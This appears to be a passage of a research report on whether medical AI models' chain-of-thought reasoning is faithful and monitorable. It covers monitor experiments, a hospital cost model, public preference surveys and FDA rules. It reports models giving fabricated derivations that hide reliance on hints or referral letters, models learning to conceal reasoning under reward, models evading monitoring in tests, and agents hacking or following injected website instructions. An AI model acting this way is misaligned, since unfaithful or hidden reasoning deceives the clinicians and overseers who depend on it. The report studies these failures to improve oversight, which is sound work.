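Here m is the lead in each run, so R is 1 if copying fully restores the lead and 0 if copying has no effect. If one small site controlled the behaviour, copying there should restore the lead more in changed cases than in unchanged ones. Only one of seven tests, a scan across many sites, showed this, and the result disappeared when the researchers checked it on cases they had not used to choose the sites. The influence may be spread across the network, or the method may be too crude to find it.

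Of the selected chains of thought, 73% mentioned the professor. That is useful to an overseer, but it doesn't show that they described the professor's influence correctly.

A better test of a medical monitor would run it with and without the model's reasoning and count how many more faults it finds with the reasoning. Davies and Bearman call this difference uplift and want developers to report it for every major model. If the uplift is near zero, a hospital has little reason to give up accuracy for readable reasoning, at least for detecting those faults.

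### A monitor that had the answer and still failed

The second experiment used computer security, where a plausible explanation of a flaw in a program can be wrong. A jury of three OpenAI models read the program, another model's reasoning and conclusion about it, and a reference answer, then rated the analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

On 59 analyses by the DeepSeek model, the jury's rating matched the human rating 42% of the time, whereas rating every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across three models, people judged 34 analyses incorrect. The jury agreed on only four of these and usually called the rest partly correct. In one case it accepted an argument that hidden null characters would make a program overflow its memory, although the functions involved all stop at the first null character. Two people who read the same material as the jury agreed with each other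 moderately well, so the task was difficult but feasible.

The 42% makes the jury look worse than it would on ordinary cases, since Li and colleagues chose many cases that monitors get wrong. Their evidence that the reasoning was faithful is also weak. When they suppressed a pattern of activity associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, but suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The experiment does show that a monitor can have all the relevant text and still miss the error. A hospital that blamed such a failure on unfaithful reasoning might buy a more faithful model when it needed a better monitor.

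Li and colleagues suggest that anyone claiming that reasoning text helps oversight should publish a short statement of what the evidence permits. It would cover the links from the model's computation to its reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. For each link, the claimant would record whether tests had supported it, had failed to support it, or had not been done. On the evidence about the professor, for example, one could use the monitor to flag similar cases but could not present the reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer. A hospital could ask for the same statement about referral letters before signing a contract.

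### Barez and Korbak on imperfect reasoning

Barez and colleagues want causal validation before anyone presents a chain of thought as an explanation. By this they mean perturbation tests like those described earlier or experiments that trace the stated steps to activity inside the network. In one example they describe, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like an ordinary derivation ending in 4, but internal analysis showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit.

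They worry about medicine in particular because 14 of the 35 medical papers in the earlier survey relied on chains of thought being real accounts of the model's reasoning. GPT-4o rated the papers from excerpts on a five-level scale, from making no claim about interpretability to relying on the reasoning for safety or deployment. A paper belonged in the top two levels if one of its methods or safety claims would fail if chains of thought were shown not to reflect the model's computation. This would include a paper whose system chose training examples by the quality of their reasoning, but not one whose system only showed the reasoning to users.

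The 40% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 35 papers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 56%. Barez and colleagues sorted 100 papers from the whole survey by hand, and their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's for 80 of them. Most of the disagreements involved papers that used chains of thought as a component but did not explicitly claim to be interpretable. The survey ends in June 2025 and covers what researchers write, which may differ from what hospitals do.

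*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) considers a different use, in which an automated monitor would read a model's reasoning and flag suspicious cases so that someone can block the response or look at it more closely. This monitor doesn't need a complete account. Models that misbehaved in tests have written things like "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", and one such sentence is enough to raise an alarm, even if the rest of the stated reasoning had no effect on what the model did. In the same way, "the family doctor suspects pneumonia, so I'll go with that" would alert a hospital to the problem in response D.

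The two positions are closer than they look. Barez and colleagues accept that a monitor can benefit from unfaithful reasoning as long as some of the incriminating information appears in the text. Korbak and colleagues accept that harmless-looking reasoning isn't strong evidence of safety, because the model may not have written down the harmful part. An admission in the text is a good reason to investigate, but a hospital that treats a lack of alerts as proof that its model is sound is relying on faithfulness it hasn't tested.

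Researchers still disagree about how often faults show up in the text. For medicine, Linzmayer and Elhadad have the most direct evidence. They planted misleading notes in medical questions and had a small OpenAI model look for the answers that the notes had corrupted. This monitor saw the original question but not the note or the correct answer. They set it to raise false alarms on 5% of normal cases.

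When it read the chains of thought of gpt-oss-120b, it caught 46% of the corrupted answers. It caught 78% after the researchers described typical signs of corruption, such as an answer that appears late without support from the earlier reasoning. Given the same description, it caught only 23% from that model's visible responses and never more than 32% from any model's responses. The 78% is optimistic because the researchers drew the signs from the same data. Corrupted answers were also harder to detect whenever the text didn't mention the note. So imperfect reasoning revealed many of the faults, as Korbak and colleagues would expect, but a hospital with level IV access would have missed at least two thirds of the corrupted answers.

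Outside medicine, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in open reasoning models. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an effect, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Level I access may help in such cases. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, translated a medical model's internal activity into words and often detected manipulation that was not visible in its answers, even to two physicians.

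### Why hard problems may force a model to reason in text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its text. The first is habit, since models learn from human writing and tend to reason in a similar way even when they could answer directly. The second is necessity, which comes from the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models.

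A transformer generates one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To produce each token, it passes information through a fixed number of layers in order. A late layer's result can get back to an early layer only as a generated token, which the network then processes as new input from the first layer. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can carry out must therefore pass through the text, much as a person doing long division needs paper once there are too many digits to hold in mind.

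In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a related limit on accuracy. When a transformer's reasoning is replaced with filler, its accuracy on a task that needs many successive steps falls to a fixed ceiling, or to chance, however it was trained.

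This guarantees that some of the reasoning is in the text, but not that people can understand it or that the text includes the part an overseer needs. It also applies only to problems with long chains of dependent steps. Working out an insulin dose from several days of meals, doses and readings might qualify. Many exam questions apparently don't, since the typical open model in the tests by Xu and colleagues was no less accurate when it answered without written reasoning. Copying a guess from a referral letter, the fault in response D, takes almost no steps, so to detect it overseers have to rely on the model's habit of mentioning what it has read, which developers can change by training.

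### Whether reasoning will stay monitorable

A model can learn concealment when it is rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable. Developers also reward short reasoning because it costs less to produce, and this can remove steps that a monitor needed.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to reverse the damage done by rewarding short reasoning. They had a model write several chains of thought and answers to each question, then rewarded each pair according to how well that reasoning predicted its own answer:

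r = (1/|o|) × [log P(o | x, z) − log (average of P(o | x, zₖ))]

In this formula, x is the question, z is the reasoning, o is the answer and |o| is the answer's length. The average covers all the chains of thought, zₖ, that the model wrote for that question. The reward is high when the answer is much more likely after z than after the other chains of thought. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one.

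They measured monitorability with two ratings proposed in the 2025 paper *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. On hard science questions, training gpt-oss-120b to be brief lowered the combined score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new reward recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Accuracy on two other sets of questions stayed the same or improved.

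The method may not help much with referral letters, because a textbook argument for pneumonia predicts the answer "pneumonia" very well whether or not the letter led the model to both. Anwar and colleagues report that faithfulness improved along with monitorability, but they did not test medical cases.

The strongest models may be getting harder to monitor. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites an evaluation that found most leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Davies and Bearman describe a decline since then. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and said that the model could do many more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests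 in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also says that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall.

A monitor that worked on a hospital's old model could therefore stop working when the hospital upgrades to a more accurate one. The hospital would have to test the monitor again after every upgrade, and the developers' reports won't replace those tests. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. They found that no company reports all five measures that Davies and Bearman consider necessary, and that differences in method make the companies' results hard to compare.

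### What it is worth to find a fault sooner

Suppose a group of hospitals diagnoses 10,000 patients a month and has to choose between two models. One is a percentage point more accurate, which means 100 more correct diagnoses a month, or 1,200 a year. The other gives faithful reasons. Each has probability p of having a fault that testing before purchase missed, such as a tendency to follow wrong guesses in letters from one group of clinics. The fault causes 200 errors a month until someone finds and fixes it. Staff take 12 months to find it without faithful reasons and one month with them.

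The expected number of errors from the fault in the first year is:

More accurate model: 12 × 200 × p = 2,400p

Faithful model: 1 × 200 × p = 200p

If p is the probability of a fault this serious, faithful reasons prevent an expected 2,200p errors but result in 1,200 fewer correct diagnoses. They are worth having if p is above 1,200 / 2,200, or about 0.55, so the hospitals would have to think such a fault was more likely than not.

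Outcome checks, which compare the model's answers with what later turned out to be wrong with the patients, can find the fault too. The faster they work, the less faithful reasons add:

| Months to find the fault without faithful reasons | Errors that faithful reasons prevent if the fault exists | Faithful model wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,200 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 1,600 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 1,200 | Never (a tie at p = 1) |
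| 3 | 400 | Never |

If outcome checks find the fault within three months, the more accurate model is the better choice at any value of p, because even a fault that is certain to occur causes only 400 extra errors.

Three months is realistic for some conditions. Suppose the model normally gets 10% of diagnoses wrong and the fault raises this to 12%. If the hospitals confirm the diagnoses of 500 patients a month, they would see about 60 errors in the first month instead of 50, a difference that could easily be chance. After three months they would see about 180 instead of 150, which chance alone would rarely produce. For a slow-growing cancer, the correct diagnosis might not be known for years.

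The threshold of 0.55 also depends heavily on how much less accurate the faithful model is. In the check by Hase and Potts described earlier, training gpt-oss-120b to disclose outside influences lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. With a loss that small, the hospitals would lose 120 correct diagnoses a year, and faithful reasons would be worth having if p were above about 0.05. With a loss of two points, faithful reasons would not be worth having at any value of p under these assumptions.

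A monitor that reads imperfect reasoning might find the fault nearly as fast. The best result from visible responses in Linzmayer and Elhadad's tests was catching 32% of errors. At that rate, the monitor would flag 64 of the 200 errors a month, along with 490 false alarms from the other 9,800 patients. This would protect individual patients poorly, but a reviewer who noticed that unusually many flagged cases came from the same clinics could find the fault within the month. The hospitals could then keep the more accurate model and most of the benefit of early detection.

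The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they aren't. A missed clot can kill, while a wrong suspicion of one may lead only to an unnecessary scan. The calculation also assumes that finding a fault is the same as knowing how to fix it. Outcome checks might show that 12% of diagnoses are wrong without showing why. The hospitals would then have to switch the model off or keep using it while they looked for the cause. If the model's stated reasons had named the letters, staff could rerun some cases without them that afternoon.

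What a hospital should ask for therefore depends on what its staff will do with the reasoning:

| Use | Main need | How to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to treat one patient | Justification | The doctor checks the argument against the chart, the scan and the patient |
| Helping a patient choose between treatments | Justification | The argument states its assumptions, so that she can reject them |
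| Contesting a decision, such as a low place on a transplant list | Faithfulness | The patient learns which facts lowered her priority |
| Counting the model as a second opinion | Faithfulness | The model discloses any reliance on the first opinion, or staff withhold that opinion from it |
| Choosing which answers a person should review | Monitorability | Staff test the monitor on known faults, with and without the reasoning |
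| Deciding whether to adopt, keep or stop a system | Outcome checks | The hospital compares diagnoses with confirmed results |
| Finding the cause of a fault and repairing it | Faithfulness | The reasons suggest a cause, and a perturbation test confirms it |

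## What patients, the public and clinicians prefer

A hospital that chooses between a more accurate model and one with more faithful explanations makes that choice for its patients. Two studies of public preferences seem to conflict. In British citizens' juries, nearly everyone chose the most accurate medical AI, even though it couldn't provide explanations for its outputs. In a Danish survey, respondents gave explanation about four times as much weight as performance.

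### The citizens' juries

In a citizens' jury, a small group that resembles the wider population hears expert witnesses, discusses a policy question for several days and then votes. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two five-day juries, each with 18 members, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The jurors had to decide whether AI systems should provide explanations for their decisions even if this makes the systems less accurate. They considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and dealing with offenders.

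For each use, they chose among three systems. System A was less accurate than human experts, but people could always trace its reasoning from start to end. System B was as accurate as the experts, and people could learn which variables affected its output but not how. System C was more accurate than the experts and gave almost no explanation.

| | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
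|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: below expert accuracy, full explanation | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| B: expert accuracy, partial explanation | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| C: above expert accuracy, no explanation | **86%** | **92%** | 25% | 22% |

With only 36 jurors, the 95% confidence interval for the stroke vote runs from about 71% to 94%. The true uncertainty is larger, because people who have talked for days don't vote independently. But the two juries voted alike on the medical scenarios, whereas on recruitment Manchester split evenly and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B. Most jurors were wary of automation beforehand, with 23 of the 36 saying they were not very or not at all comfortable with machines making more decisions without human intervention.

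Jurors who chose C for stroke said that a fast, accurate diagnosis saves lives and that patients seldom ask how a doctor made it. On kidneys, one group remarked, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That describes the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient who keeps missing out, like the woman low on the transplant list in the earlier example, has more reason to ask why.

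In the other two scenarios, jurors wanted explanations that would help a rejected applicant improve or show an offender what to change. They also doubted that a job has one best candidate, and some doubted that AI could judge whether someone would reoffend. They may have given up accuracy in these scenarios partly because they weren't sure there was a right answer. Some medical decisions also have no clear right answer. Whether Alice should have chemotherapy depends on what she wants from her remaining months, so the jurors' votes in the stroke and kidney scenarios may not apply to her case.

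The choice of witnesses may also have affected the results. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from people close to those the decisions would affect, including a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other scenarios, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff. Van der Veer and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

### The Danish survey

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,027 Danish adults using conjoint analysis. Each person saw 12 pages, each with three imaginary AI systems, and picked one system or none from each page. The researchers varied six features of the systems independently. From people's choices, they estimated how much each option for a feature raised or lowered a system's appeal, which is called the option's part-worth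 utility.

| Feature | Share of total weight | Most popular option | Least popular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | 46.8% | Physician (1.900) | AI system (-1.900) |
| Explanation | 27.3% | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.106) | None (-0.836) |
| Testing for discrimination | 14.8% | Tested (0.602) | Not tested (-0.602) |
| Performance | 6.6% | Significantly better than a physician (0.267) | As good as a physician (-0.319) |
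| Type of decision | 3.0% | Diagnosis (0.123) | Treatment planning (-0.123) |
| Severity of disease | 1.5% | Less severe only (0.060) | Any severity (-0.060) |

A feature's weight reflects the gap between its most and least popular options, so it depends on which options the researchers include. Ploug and colleagues left out systems that performed worse than a physician because they thought hospitals would be unlikely to adopt them. The 6.6% weight for performance therefore measures how much respondents cared about a system doing better than a physician, given that every system did at least as well. The researchers accept that including worse systems would probably have raised this weight.

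The survey also described performance only in words, so "significantly better" could mean one more correct diagnosis in a hundred or twenty more. Ploug and colleagues avoided percentages because people may find them hard to understand and they can suggest false precision. That is a fair concern, but as a result the survey doesn't measure how many correct diagnoses a respondent would give up for an explanation.

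The ranking held across most groups of respondents. Performance mattered somewhat more to those who were younger, better educated or more hopeful about AI. People with a chronic illness or a recent hospital stay did not differ significantly from the rest.

### How far the two studies disagree

The Danish utilities make it possible to estimate how respondents would have voted on something like the juries' choice between B and C. One adds up each system's utilities and takes the difference, d. The usual statistical model for such surveys then gives the share of people who would choose the first system:

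share = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

System C counts as significantly better performance with no explanation, so its utility is 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569. System B performs as well as a physician, but its explanation is harder to classify. The Danish survey had a middle option, "not as explainable as physician's decision", with a utility of −0.270. If B belongs there, its total is −0.270 − 0.319 = −0.589, and respondents would split almost evenly between B and C. If B's list of important variables is as good as a physician's explanation, its total is 1.106 − 0.319 = 0.787, and about 80% would choose B.

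Either reading is defensible, since doctors can't trace their own reasoning from start to finish and often name only the findings that mattered. The calculation is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that Danish respondents valued an explanation like a doctor's and cared much less about a partial one. A real disagreement remains, because at least 86% of the jurors chose C.

Deliberation could explain some of that difference. Jurors had five days to hear evidence and argue about what an error would mean for a stroke patient, while survey respondents read a short introduction before making a series of choices. It said that AI was quite good at diagnosis but sometimes made errors or treated patients unjustly, and that its decisions could be hard to explain. Ploug and colleagues consider this description accurate and the risk of bias low, but it mentioned explanation just before people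 chose. The jurors also chose between fixed packages in which more explanation always meant less accuracy, whereas many of the choices in the Danish survey included a system that was better on both.

The juries are better evidence than the survey of what people think once they understand the trade-off, but the survey better reflects what a population thinks before anyone has explained it. If a hospital buys a black box because of the juries' votes, many of its patients will probably start out closer to the Danish view.

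The survey's largest number concerns responsibility rather than accuracy or explanation. By the same formula, about 87% of respondents would choose an unexplained system with a physician responsible over a well-explained system that was itself responsible. The jurors also raised responsibility, but only in the medical scenarios, where they asked who would be accountable for a fatal misdiagnosis.

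### What clinicians say

Clinicians tend to ask for explanations more than the jurors did. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though the physicians weren't asked to accept lower accuracy in return. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that patients are used to relying on someone else's judgement, while a physician who follows an unexplained recommendation gives up part of her role and may still have to answer for the result.

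Clinicians don't necessarily trust a system more because they find it explainable. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each read one of three short descriptions of imagined cases and rated the AI system in it. A triage system averaged 3.92 for explainability and a system called OncoGuide averaged 4.54, but their trustworthiness ratings didn't differ detectably. The groups were so small that the study could detect only fairly large differences in trust.

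The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 US physicians who responded in January and February. According to its summary, over 80% use AI professionally. In the detailed figures, 72% use it for at least one task and 9% aren't sure which AI tools their practice offers. Most of this use is for paperwork and summarising research. Only 17% use AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, so most respondents were not answering from experience of diagnostic AI.

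The top two factors that physicians said would help them adopt AI were validation of its safety and efficacy, which 88% called important, and assurances about data privacy (86%). Their priorities for regulators were clear rules on liability for errors and monitoring of performance after a product goes on sale. Defenders of accuracy also recommend validation and continued monitoring. Physicians also worry about losing their skills, with 88% at least mildly concerned. A doctor who can no longer diagnose a clot would also find it harder to judge a model's explanation for diagnosing one.

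The association's official policy puts more weight on explanation. In June 2025 its delegates called for clinical AI tools to explain their outputs in a form that physicians can interpret and act on. They wanted an independent body, not the developer, to judge whether a tool is explainable, and said that explainability should not replace other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials. The independent check is valuable, but how useful it is depends on what the assessor tests. An assessor who asks only whether physicians can interpret and act on an explanation would pass response B, which any emergency doctor could understand and use. The assessor would have to rerun the case without the letter to catch B's fault.

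### Comfort with AI and human oversight

Recent US polls ask mostly about comfort with AI, and the answers vary a great deal with the question.

*Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026), from the ARISE research network, describes a nationally weighted survey led by Stanford. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) covers a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, and *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) covers a Gallup poll from November.

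| Poll | What people considered | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| ARISE | Healthcare providers using AI | About 25% comfortable |
| Pew | Their provider relying on AI for their diagnosis and treatment | 30% comfortable |
| Ohio State | AI as part of their care | 42% open to it |
| Gallup | AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that a clinician can review and override | Over half comfortable |

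Gallup described the largest role for AI and got the most favourable answer. The most likely reason is that it told respondents a clinician could overrule the system, although the polls also used different samples and dates. This explanation fits the Danish result that a physician's responsibility mattered more than any other factor.

Clinicians seem to underestimate this willingness. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 36% of primary care clinicians think their patients are comfortable with decisions by AI, about 20 points below the figure for the public. The clinicians may have been thinking of AI used without a doctor's review, so they and their patients could disagree less than the gap suggests.

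Many people are undecided. In the ARISE survey, nearly a third were neutral about their provider using AI, and 44% were neutral about physicians using it for second opinions. Of those who had already used AI for their health, 36.6% trusted it a lot or a great deal to interpret test results or scans, compared with 10.4% of those who had not. Handler and colleagues point out that people who like AI may be more likely to use it, so this difference doesn't show that using AI makes people more favourable towards it. The Ohio State figure has fallen from 52% in 2024, which suggests the opposite.

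Outside the United States, hospital patients are divided too. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.6% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give them accurate information about their diagnosis.

Attitudes also depend on what the AI decides, as they did in the juries. About half or more of Pew's respondents were open to AI analysing scans or laboratory results if a person reviewed its work. For insurance decisions, 46% wanted no AI at all and only 5% would let it decide alone. Patients may want to contest an insurer's refusal, and *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) found similar worries in online posts. Some posts described physicians having to "outsmart AI bots" to get treatment approved, and a recurring complaint was that clinicians struggle to validate or challenge unexplained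 recommendations.

These polls show that patients want a doctor in charge, but not what the doctor needs to fill that role. The right to override the model helps the woman with the clot only if her doctor notices that "pneumonia" is wrong, and the earlier trials give no assurance that the doctor will, with or without an explanation. Patients who ask for human review want the doctor to catch the model's mistakes. They have no reason to know whether faithful explanations, a separate monitor or a record of the model's past errors would best achieve that.

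### Faithful or merely convincing explanations

None of these studies asked people whether they cared if an explanation gave the model's real reasons. The Danish survey defined explanation by comparison with a physician's, and Ploug and colleagues say this reveals little about what kind of explanation respondents wanted. Doctors' accounts aren't always faithful, so a system could be "equally explainable" without giving faithful explanations.

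The juries came closer to testing whether people value faithful explanation, because System A's reasoning could be traced from start to end and its explanation was therefore a true account of its process. Only one of the 72 votes in the medical scenarios went to A. But A was also less accurate than human experts, so the votes show only that jurors wouldn't accept lower accuracy in exchange for full traceability. They could still have seen some value in it.

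Jurors also had no option like a modern chatbot, which combines accuracy like C's with fluent reasons that look like A's. A juror offered that option would probably conclude that the trade-off had disappeared. Unlike the jurors who accepted C, who knew they were getting no explanation, a patient who reads response B believes she has one.

Research on preferences often can't detect this difference. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects questions that researchers have asked users. Many are about trust, such as whether an explanation increases the user's trust in the model's predictions. A doctor could honestly answer yes after reading response B. The mere presence of an explanation may even increase trust. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who tried a tool for planning nurses' shifts valued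 its explanations and spent more time looking at them, but they didn't accept significantly more of its advice or feel more confident in their decisions. The study connects this to "placebic" explanations, which raise trust whatever they contain. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

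*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) found that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations that describe causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the answer. For the woman with the clot, such an explanation might be, "Without your recent operation, pneumonia would have been more likely."

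Counterfactual explanations have the advantage that they can be tested. If the explanation is about the model, a hospital can delete the operation from the file and run the model again. In response B, the diagnosis would stay the same, showing that the explanation was false, but the reader would have been just as satisfied with it before the test. So the preferences in all these studies may be for plausible explanations, or for justifications, and a developer could satisfy them without making a model more faithful.

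Researchers could test these preferences by offering people three systems that give the doctor the same role. The first is right 92% of the time and gives no reasons. The second is equally accurate and gives convincing reasons that often omit what produced the answer. The third is right 90% of the time and gives reasons that have passed perturbation tests. Participants would choose once after seeing only the accuracy figures and sample explanations, and again after learning how the explanations did in the tests. The number who switched would show how many had assumed the explanations were faithful.

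### How much preferences should count

Ploug and colleagues argue that public preferences should influence policy because policies that let people protect and pursue their own interests respect their autonomy, and because decision makers in a democracy should represent the people's interests. They think ethical, legal and professional concerns should count too, so preferences alone shouldn't decide policy. Van der Veer and colleagues draw on the juries to argue against a rule that everyone is always entitled to an explanation of an AI decision, because it might go against what patients want and what is good for them. They suggest different rules for different fields.

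Both positions are reasonable, but a preference can rest on a factual mistake. One juror feared that doctors would follow a machine's wrong advice, especially if it gave no explanation. In the trial by Xu, Hu and colleagues, however, written explanations made laypeople more likely to accept the AI's errors. If a patient wants explanations because she thinks they will protect her from misdiagnosis, a hospital that supplies persuasive ones may protect her less. It would serve her better by finding out what reduces errors.

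Only patients can answer other questions, such as how much it matters to them to know why they were refused a kidney, or whether they would accept a slightly higher risk of error to be able to challenge the decision. Evidence about preferences is most useful for these questions, but it is also weakest here, because the jurors mostly imagined patients who benefited and the Danish respondents chose among systems for diagnosis and treatment, not for rationing.

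The minority's preferences also matter. Even in the stroke scenario, 10 of the 36 jurors thought it very or fairly important for a patient to get an explanation, although only five voted for a system that explained more. A hospital can't buy a different model for each patient, but it can offer different kinds of explanation after the diagnosis. Most patients could receive the doctor's own justification, while anyone who contested a decision could ask the hospital to investigate what had produced it.

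However people weigh accuracy against explanation, their wish to be told about AI sets a minimum for disclosure. According to the Pew Research Center, 72% of US adults say it is extremely or very important that a provider tells them if it is using AI in their care. People who care whether AI was used would probably also care whether its stated reasons were real, though Pew didn't ask about this. A hospital could respect both concerns without reducing accuracy by telling patients that it used a model and adding the honest label described earlier.

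## What regulators and courts require

American, European and British regulators all want evidence that a medical AI works, and most also want some kind of explanation. None expressly requires anyone to test whether the reasons an AI gives are the ones that produced its answer. A 2025 ruling by the European Union's highest court, in a dispute over a mobile phone contract, comes closest to requiring this.

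### The independent-review test in the United States

In the United States, the FDA regulates software intended for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals. The exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has four conditions, and software must meet all of them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets them:

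1. The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. Its maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

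The fourth condition is the independent-review test. To meet it, the FDA recommends telling doctors what the software is for, what information it uses, how its developers built and validated it, and what was missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The FDA says doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. These are recommendations, and a company may meet the condition another way. The guidance sets no minimum accuracy, but the FDA recommends describing the results of validation studies so that doctors can judge how well the software might work for their patients.

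One of the FDA's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure, passes partly because it shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a guideline. If developers built the program from the guideline's rules, it has to do this matching to produce the list, so the explanation is faithful. A language model can write the same explanation without having done the matching.

Another example, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, fails because the company discloses too little. It doesn't adequately explain which information the software takes from the patient's record, or give enough detail about the data used to develop and validate the algorithm. Doctors also can't find out the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". The word "influenced" implies cause, so the guidance appears to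 call for a faithful account. But it gives no way to check that the variables listed by a company or in a model's output are the ones that influenced the recommendation.

The FDA's final guidance on clinical decision support software says that developers may sometimes need usability testing. At a town hall in March, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA's Aneesh Deoras said that the agency had no specific recommendations on what such testing should show. Usability testing could show that doctors understand an explanation and can find the facts it mentions, but not that the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output.

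The FDA may also be asking for less detail than it used to. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, the agency's 2022 guidance called for labels to describe the algorithm's logic in detail, but the agency now accepts a description of the developer's general approach. This helps companies that use language models, because nobody can write out the logic of a network with billions of parameters.

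### A sound rationale that the model did not use

Response B, which copied the right diagnosis from the referral letter, would probably not qualify for the exemption, for reasons other than its unfaithful explanation. If the model analysed the woman's X-ray itself, it would fail the first condition, although it could use a radiologist's written report. The FDA also treats a specific diagnosis as failing the third condition, and overlooks this only when a single option is clinically appropriate. Response B gave a single diagnosis when pneumonia was a plausible alternative. The agency also thinks that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Although Deoras said that an acute care setting doesn't by itself determine whether software is exempt, a suspected clot in the lung needs attention quickly.

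A less urgent case is a better test. Suppose a man has had a dry cough for ten weeks. He started taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug that can cause such a cough, three months ago, and a radiologist has reported that his chest X-ray is normal. His family doctor wrote in a letter, "Probably the ramipril." A clinic's language model reads the text of his file and lists three possible causes in order: ramipril, asthma and acid reflux. Its explanation for putting ramipril first cites the timing, the dry cough and the normal X-ray, but the actual reason was the doctor's letter. When someone removes the letter and reruns the model, asthma comes first.

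Suppose a company's software uses only text, gives several options and leaves the doctor plenty of time. The company has also described the model's purpose, inputs, development and validation, and linked each suggestion to a guideline. Whether the software passes then depends on what "the basis" for a recommendation means.

If "the basis" means the medical case for the recommendation, the software meets the condition. The doctor can check the date of the prescription, read the guideline and decide for herself whether to stop the drug. This reading fits the purpose Congress gave for the condition, because a justification is enough to let her avoid relying primarily on the software.

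If "the basis" means whatever led the software to its recommendation, the explanation fails because it leaves out the letter. The FDA's mammogram example supports this reading, as does its advice that recommendations should be based on inputs that "do not omit material information".

In practice the software would probably be treated as exempt. Companies don't have to submit exempt software to the FDA before selling it, so they usually decide for themselves whether it meets the conditions. The exemption also depends on what the software is intended to do, and a company that has never tested the reasons its model gives can sincerely intend them to help doctors. Deoras said that software using a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review, and that the FDA may ask about usability testing if it has doubts. This software would do well in a usability test, because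 the doctor would find every fact the model cited and every fact would be correct.

*FDA loosens the reins*, from the law firm McDermott, advises companies using language models to consider whether their training data is accessible enough for doctors to complete an independent review. But that access would not reveal what happened to the man with the cough.

### What regulated devices have to show

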